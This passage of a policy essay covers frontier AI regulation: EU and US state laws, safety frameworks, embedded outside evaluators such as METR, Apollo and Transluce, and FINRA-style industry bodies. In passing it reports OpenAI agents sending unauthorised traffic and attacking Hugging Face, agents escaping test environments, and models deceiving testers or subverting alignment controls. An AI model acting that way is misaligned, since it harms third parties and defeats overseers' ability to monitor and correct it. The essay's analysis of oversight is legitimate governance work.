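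The Code gives signatories two days to file a first report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. It also requires them to report stolen model weights even if nobody is hurt, which California does not.

The EU also comes closer to Ayres and Braithwaite's ladder. The AI Office can begin with a structured dialogue, and if the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that offer legally binding. If this fails, the Commission can require safeguards, fine the developer, or restrict or withdraw the model. A developer with worldwide turnover of $30 billion could face a fine of up to $900 million. If the chance of detection were 20%, that fine would deter breaches worth less than $180 million to the developer, while California's maximum fine would deter only those worth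 less than $200,000.

The EU's 2026 amendments came from a November 2025 Commission proposal, mainly to postpone the act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. The proposal did not change the duties of frontier developers or the August 2026 start of enforcement against them.

There has been little enforcement so far. New York's and Illinois's penalties aren't in force yet, and the Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months. The most informative dispute so far under California's SB 53 began in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group outside government, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own safety framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also act autonomously for long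 periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

Whoever was right, the dispute was about the meaning of OpenAI's own document. A court would have to interpret a text that the defendant wrote and can revise.

### One promise under each regime

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework that, before every release, it will test whether the model can help with biological weapons and have outside experts attack the model for four weeks. A rival then announces a launch, and the developer wants to drop the outside testing to save time.

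If a company's safety framework is purely voluntary, the company can skip the testing it promised, at the risk of embarrassment and perhaps a complaint that it deceived consumers.

If a developer's framework promises four weeks of outside testing, skipping it violates SB 53 while the promise is still in the framework. The developer can avoid a violation by changing the framework first. Because it has 30 days to publish the change, the notice could apparently come after the launch. The release report must still truthfully disclose how far outside evaluators took part. SB 53 therefore requires a developer to be honest and to follow whatever framework it has at the time, but it doesn't require four weeks of outside testing from a developer that has openly dropped the promise.

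In the EU, a developer can't remove its duty to evaluate the model by rewriting its framework, because that duty comes from the act. A developer that has signed the Code would also normally need independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer looked early enough and found nobody qualified. The developer must send the AI Office any change to its framework within five business days, and must normally submit its report on the model by release.

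The EU developer could cut outside testing from four weeks to two, but it would have trouble dropping it altogether. It would still choose the biological test and propose the score that counts as dangerous. The AI Office can dispute those choices and run its own evaluation.

### When a developer lowers its own standard

The main weakness of the American laws is that a developer can comply by setting a low standard and meeting it. Suppose company A's framework allows a release if the model helps novices complete fewer than 40% of the steps in a biological test, and company B's sets the limit at 10%. If a model scores 25%, A can release it as it is, while B has to add safeguards or hold it back, and both companies comply with the law. B's stricter limit also exposes it to a penalty if it releases the model without those safeguards, which A would not face.

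Ayobami (2025), in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, uses a similar example to argue for common thresholds. Vague wording makes the problem worse. Meta's framework, for instance, depended on whether a model would provide "significant uplift" or "uniquely enable" a threat, and two honest assessors could easily disagree about either. Ayobami proposes that regulators define each risk level by listing tasks that a model at that level can perform, and then set required actions for each level. A model at a high level could not go on sale unless safeguards had reduced the risk.

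Bank regulation provides a less demanding way to set minimum content. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks designed the scenarios in their own stress tests, which estimate whether a bank could survive a bad economy. After the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Federal Reserve supplied the scenarios, but banks could still use their own models to estimate the effects. An AI regulator could similarly specify a threat, such as a novice with a laboratory and six months, and let each developer design the test. Developers' results would be easier to compare, and the regulator wouldn't need to know the best way to run every evaluation.

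A legislature could also set a general limit on risk in addition to the developer's own rules. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's governor signed in December 2025 prohibited releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The 2026 amendments removed this prohibition. "Unreasonable" is vague, and developers had reason to worry about how a court would interpret it after an accident. But without such a limit, a state has no obvious way under these acts to challenge a framework that addresses every topic but does so badly.

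Requiring a regulator to approve each developer's framework would restore the missing step of Ayres and Braithwaite's design. With so few developers, the regulator could read every framework closely. Recognising a bad one would be harder, and approval might reassure the public more than it should. Approval could also delay improvements. A slow agency would have held up the changes that strengthened Anthropic's framework as well as those that weakened it.

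The law could treat changes that strengthen a developer's safety framework differently from changes that weaken it. A developer could strengthen its framework at once but would have to announce a weaker safeguard, say, 60 days before relying on it. Employees, rivals and officials could then object before a model's release instead of reading the justification afterwards. Companies would argue about which changes count as weakening, since many revisions do some of both, but a regulator could apply the waiting period whenever it was unsure. This requires much less expertise than approving the whole framework.

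Audits alone don't solve this problem. The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer complied with the act and its own framework, not whether the framework is good enough, so Company A would pass. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill introduced in February, would make matters worse. It would shield a developer from liability for critical harms that it didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Publishing a plan would then help protect a developer from liability even if a more careful company would have prevented the harm.

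### Models that stay inside the company

Mehta (2026) notes in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that many duties begin only when a developer releases a model, but companies usually use their most capable models internally first. He considers internal systems among the least governed parts of frontier AI. The EU's AI Act imposes some duties during development, but he finds that tools a company never intends to put on the market remain largely outside formal regulation.

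Several requirements in the American laws apply before a model is released. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a large enough model. Its framework has to describe how it reviews risks before using a model extensively inside the company, and how it handles a model that gets around oversight. It must report critical incidents whether or not the model is public.

A developer that keeps a model to itself never has to publish the release report, because all three acts define deployment as making a model available to a third party. Instead, it sends state officials a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California the developer can choose the alternative schedule, whereas New York's office has to agree to it.

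California originally planned to make these internal assessments public but removed that requirement late in the process. Secrecy is defensible because an assessment might describe weaknesses an attacker could use. But it leaves the public dependent on officials who have no duty to test the model and may lack the expertise to notice what a summary omits. Developers' reporting duty covers "any assessment", so a developer that does few assessments has little to report unless its own framework commits it to more.

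Mehta proposes tightening controls on internal models as the possible damage grows, in the way that banks must hold more capital against riskier assets. One of his measures is:

effective compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach range from 0 to 1. Suppose a model was trained with 10^26 operations and has an autonomy of 0.8, but can access so few systems that its reach is 0.1. Its score is 8 × 10^24. If the company connects it to many more internal systems and its reach rises to 0.5, the score rises fivefold to 4 × 10^25, even though the company has neither retrained nor released the model. The higher score would trigger measures such as stronger isolation or an independent audit.

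A second measure would make shallow testing harder to disguise because it weights each hour of testing by the tester's independence and access to the model. Mehta gives access to only the model's answers a weight of 0.2 and full access to its internals a weight of 1, so 500 hours of the first would count the same as 100 hours of the second if the testers are equally independent. He calls the weights placeholders, and nobody has shown that the scores predict harm. Still, making safeguards depend on what a model can reach seems better suited to internal use than waiting for a release date.

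### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan go further and argue for what they call entity-based regulation, in which the law applies to developers because of the kind of company they are, not because of any particular model. Their illustrative test covers any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on researching and developing broadly capable AI.

One argument is that training computation is becoming harder to define and a worse guide to danger. A regulator would have to decide whether to count failed training runs or the computation used to generate artificial training data. A capable model might also design a successor efficient enough to fall below a computation threshold. States could answer these questions differently and end up covering different models.

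A trigger based on dangerous capabilities wouldn't necessarily be better than one based on spending. Developers would have a reason not to look for such capabilities, because finding one would bring the model under the law. A spending threshold avoids this incentive, and a company knows before training begins roughly how much it will spend.

Their stronger argument is that some risks aren't tied to a single model. A company might fail to protect a secret training method or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might use a model to trade on financial markets, where the risk also depends on the company's other systems and strategies. Two models might also be more dangerous together than apart, for example if one can act autonomously and the other knows about biological weapons.

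Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this to banking, where a failure in a bank's processes can quickly make a safe product risky. By contrast, a manufacturer's actions don't usually make a drug more dangerous after it ships. Frontier AI seems closer to banking in this respect, since developers keep changing their models, the software around them and who can use them.

Under this approach, a company would report at regular intervals on dangerous capabilities found in anything it was training, storing or using, and would report major decisions between those dates. Nobody would have to decide whether an update counted as a new model, and internal use would be covered without a special provision. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave open how demanding the safety rules should be, with options ranging from simple disclosure to inspections like those at nuclear plants.

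The state laws are already a hybrid, because they use computation and revenue to decide which companies are covered and then regulate some company-wide practices, such as internal governance. But the framework applies only to models above the computation threshold, so even a large developer's smaller models can fall outside it. The revenue test also doesn't cover a company that spends billions on research before it has much to sell, though Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would.

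A company could try to split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the limit. Courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and with so few frontier developers, the split would be fairly easy to spot. The more serious objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies that spend far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this and admit they have no very good answer. Strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models could threaten personal liberty, and might not work without international cooperation. They favour heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, and would keep special rules for the largest developers because the newest risks are likely to appear at those companies first.

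## Independent checks introduced by contract before law

The independent audits that Illinois requires don't begin until 2028. Until then, a developer can give outsiders access by private agreement, as Anthropic and OpenAI both did in late 2026. The value of such an agreement depends on what it allows the outsiders to do.

### Five powers

Suppose an evaluator inside a company suspects that its monitoring misses agents that break out of their test environment. The power to see lets her read the logs and question the engineers, and the power to publish lets her tell the public what she finds. If a manager disagrees with her, the power to escalate lets her take the matter to the board or an outside body. The power to stop lets her keep the agents switched off until the company fixes the problem. If she is also safe from dismissal, the company can't end her contract or cut her funding for doing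 any of this.

An evaluator can have some of these powers without the others. An evaluator who sees everything but cannot publish is in effect a consultant, and one who can publish but has little access is in much the same position as any outside critic. All the other powers depend on protection from dismissal, because a company that can end the agreement at any time can take them back.

### Publication, then a contract, then a law

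*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes an order for granting such powers, starting with disclosures that one company would make on its own. The company would name the people who can stop a training run or a release, and keep a record of each important decision and who made it. For each new generation of models, it would report how long the model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. It would also state in advance which checks must be finished before its next major step.

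A contract would then give outsiders the power to halt certain actions by the company. A team inside each developer would have the same access as an employee, but its pay would come from a pooled fund so that no company paid its own supervisors. The team would take a concern to a named senior person, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each stage. It could halt a short, published list of actions, such as starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set capability level, or letting agents operate outside a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment). The people with this power would not report to the chief executive, and the company could not dismiss them.

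Law would come last, with licensing, compulsory reporting and sanctions that also bind companies that would never have signed.

Publication comes first in this scheme because a company can do it next week without anyone's agreement. A company that goes first gives up little, since it reveals how it makes decisions but not what its models can do, and it doesn't have to slow down. Rosenbacke and colleagues also think that ambitious proposals stall while people argue over the details. The contract comes before the law because it builds expertise and expectations while legislators are still drafting. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that American bank supervision began as an agreement among banks.

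Their historical support is thin. They collected fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to product recalls, and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted. But they picked the fifty as illustrations and accept that these aren't evidence that the same arrangements would work for AI. Three of the four also work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.

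Outsiders also learn very little from publication alone, because they see only what the company chooses to write down. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect much of what companies publish to be fluent and impossible to check, and expect markets to conclude that someone has dealt with the problem.

### Waiting for enough signatures

Giving an outsider the power to stop a developer brings back the competitive problem that publication avoids. In the earlier example of two developers, if only A accepted this power and B weakened its safeguards, A would earn $700 million instead of $900 million. A therefore has no commercial reason to sign such a contract alone.

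Rosenbacke and colleagues would solve this by having the stops on training and release take effect only when a set number of developers have signed, much as a treaty takes effect only when enough countries have ratified it. If the contract in the example needs both signatures and only A signs, it isn't in force and A still earns $900 million. If B signs too, both earn $1 billion. Signing therefore can't leave A worse off, and it may leave A $100 million better off.

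A contract is harder to arrange with more companies. If six developers must all sign, any one of them can block it. If four signatures are enough, the contract starts sooner, but the other two developers can take customers from the four that slow down. An agreement among rivals to hold back models might also need an antitrust waiver, as Amodei's plan for coordination might.

The harder problem is keeping companies in the contract. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that a contract "binds least when it matters most". A developer facing a stop that would set it back years can withdraw, restructure, or move the work to a country the contract doesn't reach. Suppose the exit fee is $500 million. A company would stay if a stop cost it $200 million, but not if it cost $5 billion. The most expensive stops will often concern the most capable models, which may also be the most dangerous. A higher exit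 fee would help, but fewer companies would sign.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose getting investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers to insist on supervision, so that a developer that withdrew from it would lose much more than the fee. That could work if enough of them joined in, though some large cloud providers, such as Google and Microsoft, also build models and would be enforcing supervision on their rivals. Even then, Rosenbacke and colleagues think the arrangement would bind only companies that are willing to be supervised, and that statute is necessary for the others.

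### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Formal access for outside evaluators is recent. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explained that METR, an evaluation nonprofit, had only tried informal procedures with Anthropic, OpenAI and others, and had no formal arrangements or access commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI later gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, including the raw reasoning that the models write before answering. The companies could redact the report but had no right to approve it, and any of them could withdraw at any time.

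After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. They initially got two days on site and ended up with six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had access to more material than they could analyse well in that time, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

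Anthropic went much further on 15 October 2026. It gave six METR staff company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that employees can otherwise talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

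METR is the only evaluator on these terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. So "independent evaluators" can work under very different terms, even when they review the same company.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors. Apollo Research has six people inside the company for four months to examine whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment and controls (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce has six weeks to examine how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged that the scope is narrower than METR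 had proposed. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

The table compares the three agreements whose terms are clearest.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| See | Close to an employee's access, with three exclusions | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; pre-approved employees | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
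| Publish | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can criticise | Two reports; redactions of confidential information | Own report, with redactions; nothing on internal-only models |
| Escalate | Can object publicly to redactions | OpenAI's dispute process | OpenAI executives, then a board committee |
| Stop | None announced | None announced | None |
| Safe from dismissal | No guarantee announced | Fixed term; no guarantee announced | Fixed term, no payment; OpenAI approves the staff |

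Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access isn't comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss problems with one another. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This would probably discourage an engineer who wanted to reveal that the company had skipped a test.

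OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. This is a fair defence of a first attempt. Mowshowitz was glad the programme existed, since nobody had forced OpenAI to start it, but he thought it fell short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI may still have been under pressure. It linked the programme to its commitments under the September accord, and California sued the company the same week.

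The restrictions on publishing matter as much as the limits on access. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, which helps readers see where the gaps are. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

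Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found that an internal model deceived its testers more often than the released ones, it could tell the board committee but not the public. This is a serious gap, because some of the worst incidents of the summer happened during internal testing.

OpenAI can also request delays before publication, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In its September principles for outside assessors, it had already asked for time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a finding that the company's tests are poor, since readers can't use that to attack anyone.

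When Transluce and OpenAI disagree, Transluce can go to its contact at the company, then to executives, then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also go directly to the committee, which will receive the full, unredacted findings. This lets Transluce bypass a reluctant manager, but the final appeal is still within OpenAI's governance structure. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of the company's leaders recommends safeguards, senior leadership can accept or reject the recommendations, and the same board committee oversees the decisions, so nobody outside OpenAI can hold back a model.

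Funding threatens evaluators' independence less than one might expect. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as a requirement, which rules out evaluators that own Anthropic shares or depend on the company financially.

But both companies choose who evaluates them. Transluce hopes to carry out a fuller assessment with deeper access in early 2027, and the details aren't final. It could lose that opportunity by annoying OpenAI, even though no money is involved. Evaluators also build their reputations on access that others don't have. A contract that guaranteed the next assessment before the evaluator wrote the current report would reduce this pressure.

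### What METR found at Anthropic

On 20 October 2026, METR published a review of the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings from Anthropic's latest risk report. In that section, Anthropic had argued that the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

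METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Some examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This last finding is the best evidence so far that contractual access is worth having. METR saw material the public couldn't, revised its opinion to one less favorable to Anthropic, and published the result. An evaluator working from the public report alone would have been too optimistic. The public still has to trust METR's reading of the examples, but METR has less reason than Anthropic to interpret them favorably.

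Earlier reviews also went beyond the published evidence. To review Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automated AI research, METR used five passages Anthropic had redacted, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, as listed in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but indicated that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone (METR, 2026). In a separate exercise, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

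The October review came out only five days after Anthropic announced the wider access, so it mostly reflects earlier arrangements. Employee-like access may produce better evidence, but it can't fix methods that might miss the danger, and Anthropic has no legal duty to act on what METR finds. If the risk is low mainly because the models aren't capable enough, each large improvement in capability also makes METR's reassurance less relevant.

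Timing limits short engagements even more. OpenAI engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. If insiders with full access needed about two months, a six-week pilot could easily end before its assessors understood what they had seen.

Researchers have proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels to show such differences. It runs from AAL-1, an audit of a system over a limited period, to AAL-4, continuous verification that should hold up even against deception. The researchers argue that publishing more information can't replace audits, because many security details are legitimately confidential and need expert interpretation. Even the best outside assessments of AI still lack features that are standard in older industries.

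The Transluce pilot seems closest to AAL-1. METR's access at Anthropic looks more continuous, but METR has doubts about detecting a higher risk, which puts the arrangement well short of AAL-4. A scale like this would be useful in contracts as well as laws. If the September accord named a level, for example, a company couldn't satisfy the accord with a very shallow check.

### The case for mandatory audits before release

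Many critics think that private agreements don't reduce the competitive pressure on developers. A developer can learn more about the risk from an evaluator's report, but it would still lose the market to a rival if it waited. If the law required every developer to pass an independent audit before release, and let a public authority block any model that failed, no company covered by the law would lose ground to another by being careful. Producing good evidence of safety would be the quickest way to market. A developer also couldn't leave the scheme after a bad audit.

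This argument is right about incentives. It matches the two-company example and avoids the exit problem that Rosenbacke and colleagues concede. The state can also get evidence that a company would prefer to keep private. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that when California sued OpenAI in November, the state's Attorney General described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October. The two may be counting differently, but a court, unlike an embedded assessor, can settle that by ordering the company to produce documents.

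The usual reply is that there are too few auditors, methods and standards. The shortage of auditors may be the easiest to fix. If the United States has five to ten frontier developers and each needs a team of six auditors, the size of METR's team at Anthropic, the country needs 30 to 60 auditors. They are hard to find, and METR is already working at Anthropic and OpenAI. But a legal requirement with a known start date would give more people a reason to train, and Illinois's 2028 deadline may have this effect.

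Methods are a bigger obstacle, as METR's October review shows. If a law blocked a model only when the auditor thought it was probably dangerous, Anthropic's models would have passed, going by METR's best guess. If the law instead required evidence that confidently ruled out dangerous misalignment, Anthropic's report would have failed, according to METR. The evidence is the same in both cases, so the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. Legislators would have to settle that, because auditors cannot determine it by testing a model.

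Supporters of mandatory audits can answer that a strict standard would push companies to develop better methods, since they couldn't sell anything without them. It might, but it might also block useful models for years if the methods proved very hard to develop, or push auditors to approve models based on weak tests. An official pass based on a weak test could be worse than no audit, because people would rely on it.

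An audit before release would also come too late for incidents during internal training and testing, such as the Hugging Face attack. The stops that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose for training runs, and for agents operating outside a sandbox, are better suited to such incidents, whether a contract or a law imposes them.

Legislators could require developers to give auditors access, and could guarantee auditors the right to publish their findings and protection from dismissal, well before the science is good enough to ask auditors to decide which models are safe. A judge can much more easily tell whether a company refused to hand over its logs than whether its model is misaligned.

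## Industry bodies that write rules under government supervision

Auditors need a standard to check developers against, and someone has to write and update it. In American finance, self-regulatory organisations do much of this work. These are industry bodies that write and enforce rules for their members under a government supervisor. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, called for a similar American-led body to test frontier models before release and slow the industry down if necessary, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*.

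### How FINRA works

Hassabis's model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Thomas (2026) writes in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that a firm must join FINRA before it can trade securities, and has no rival body to choose instead. Industry fees pay for FINRA's $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as that of its supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

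FINRA drafts the rules on its members' conduct, and the SEC can approve, reject or change them. Major rule changes go out for public comment first and often take a few months. Minor changes take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. The SEC also sets requirements for FINRA's board, where most directors must be independent of the industry.

FINRA examines firms and investigates suspected breaches. It can fine a firm, make it repay customers, suspend it or bar it permanently. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. Because a firm must be a member to trade, a permanent bar ends its business, and that threat probably gives the smaller penalties much of their force.

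FINRA's record is mixed. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found that about 7% of American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015 had a record of misconduct, and that these advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half lost their jobs after misconduct, but other firms hired many of them. These figures suggest that FINRA left many repeat offenders in the industry, though they don't show how much misconduct there would have been without it.

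A worse failure involved FINRA's predecessor, which supervised the Nasdaq market. Christie and Schultz found in 1994 that dealers almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. Two academics had noticed apparent collusion that the industry's own regulator had not stopped. The SEC responded by requiring more varied boards, with seats for the public.

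Thomas notes that the SEC has compared this model with others and consistently concluded that the model's expertise, flexibility and low cost outweigh the risk of capture. This is some evidence in its favor, although the SEC was judging a system that it runs.

### A supervised body for frontier AI

Thomas, a Harvard law student, wants Congress to build the same structure for AI. A new federal agency would supervise the Frontier Model Forum. Every major frontier developer except xAI already belonged to the Forum when he wrote in April 2026. Congress would require developers to join if they exceeded certain thresholds, for example in computation, revenue or research spending.

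Suppose a member's model scores above a set threshold on the forum's test for biological risk. The developer would have to run further tests and submit the results before release. If the results were inadequate, it would have to add safeguards or hold the model back. If it released the model anyway, the forum could suspend the model and fine the company, or in extreme cases bar it from operating. The agency could also have power to sue if the forum did nothing.

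The agency would have the final say over rules and penalties, partly because the Constitution limits how far Congress can hand government power to private bodies.

In the earlier example, each of two developers gained $200 million by weakening a safeguard. Having a model suspended could easily cost a company more than that, and its rival would face the same rule. The forum could also pay market salaries, which governments struggle to do, and borrow safety researchers from its members to help write audit rules. Minor rule changes, such as an updated test, would take effect immediately, though the agency could suspend them later.

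Thomas thinks this is the most realistic bargain available in Congress. Safety advocates would get enforceable rules, developers would help write them, and companies that want one federal law instead of many state laws would have something to offer in exchange.

Each member would have a board seat, alongside independent directors whom the agency approves. The forum might have only a dozen members, and some own parts of others. According to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, Microsoft holds roughly 27% of OpenAI, and Amazon has a stake in Anthropic. If the board voted on a rule that would delay OpenAI's next model, both OpenAI and Microsoft could have a financial stake in the release.

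Thomas accepts that a small membership concentrates power, and he recommends strong independent representation, protection for whistleblowers and an agency willing to intervene. He also argues that a fraudster like Bernie Madoff, who hid among thousands of brokers, would find it harder to hide among a dozen developers. One company's misconduct probably would be easier to spot, but a dozen companies can agree on a low standard more easily than 3,000 can.

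### The body that the companies are planning

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a standards body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), that would be much weaker than one supervised by government. On 24 September 2026, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. OpenAI had already confirmed that the three companies were working on the idea, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. In early December there was still no reliable confirmation of a launch.

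The three companies had first wanted federal oversight, as Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved. This account comes from unnamed people familiar with the talks, whom 李 cites in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

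SAFA would support outside testing before release, write common rules for reporting incidents, and specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments. It would also certify auditors, which would fill a gap in the September accord. The planners had not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself. One possible scientific adviser was Beth Barnes, who heads METR, although the companies had not yet approached everyone on their list. If she accepted, she would advise the body that certifies auditors while running one of the main organisations that might need its certificate.

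| | FINRA | Thomas's proposal | SAFA as planned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Membership | Compulsory for brokerage firms | Compulsory above set thresholds | Undecided |
| Supervision | SEC approves or changes rules | New federal agency approves or changes rules | None |
| Penalties | Fines, repayment, suspension, permanent bar | Fines, suspension of a model, bar from operating | None reported |

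SAFA would copy FINRA without the features that make FINRA's rules hard to escape. A developer that broke a SAFA standard would risk embarrassment, much as it does now, although shared definitions could make breaches easier to show.

Constantin (2026) reported in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that company leaders Hassabis, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei agreed in July on independent testing and an American-led body but disagreed about Washington's role. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* holds that democratic governments, rather than companies acting alone, must ultimately determine the rules. By that standard, SAFA can only serve until governments set the rules themselves.

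### Competing private regulators

A single body can set one low standard for everybody. Two other proposals would have several private regulators compete under government oversight instead.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call their version regulatory markets. The government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Each developer must use one of these regulators but can choose which. Developers gain some choice of method, regulators earn money by finding better or cheaper methods, and officials don't have to write the technical details.

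Developers would be tempted to choose the regulator that asked least of them. The government can guard against this by checking results and withdrawing the licence of any regulator whose clients fall short. This could work for frequent harms. If one regulator's clients had 40 data breaches a year and another's had 10, officials would soon notice. It would work less well for catastrophes, because two regulators could both report none for years even if one tolerated ten times as much risk as the other.

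Thomas points out that officials would therefore have to develop and run their own tests to check the auditors, which would duplicate the auditors' work. He would rather have one body do the audits, or have auditors follow a set process that officials can verify more easily.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary system in which the government would authorise private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Certification would protect developers from tort claims, which are lawsuits for damages, when customers misuse their models. Ball thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly. He wants several bodies to try different approaches because nobody yet knows which works best.

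How many developers joined would depend on what the protection was worth to them. Suppose a developer has assets of $100 billion, and there is a 0.1% chance each year that someone uses its model to do $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. But the developer can't pay more than it has, so its own expected loss is at most $100 million, a tenth of the total. It would spend no more than that to gain the protection. The protection would also prevent victims from recovering damages from a certified developer for misuse of its model. By contrast, Amodei's November proposals would keep companies liable even if they followed every safety rule, InfoCom reports.

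Ball's scheme includes a collective penalty to keep standards up. As Thomas describes it, a body could lose its certification over one member's safety lapse, and all its members would then lose their protection. This would give developers a reason to avoid lax bodies and to watch one another. A body with only one or two members would create little of this pressure, so Thomas suggests a minimum size. But if a body covered all the leading developers, officials might never dare to remove their protection all at once.

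California's SB 813 contained a similar offer when Thomas wrote about it, five months before the state enacted the bill. A commission would license private auditors, called independent verification organisations, to check developers against a standard, and the companies they verified could gain liability benefits. Thomas objected that a developer under competitive pressure could choose not to take part.

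### When rivals agree on safety limits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They condemn a few kinds automatically, and agreements to limit output are a standard example. A joint pause in AI development could count as one, as Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

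Safety might not be a defence even under the rule of reason. An association of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would endanger the public by lowering the quality of engineering. The court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

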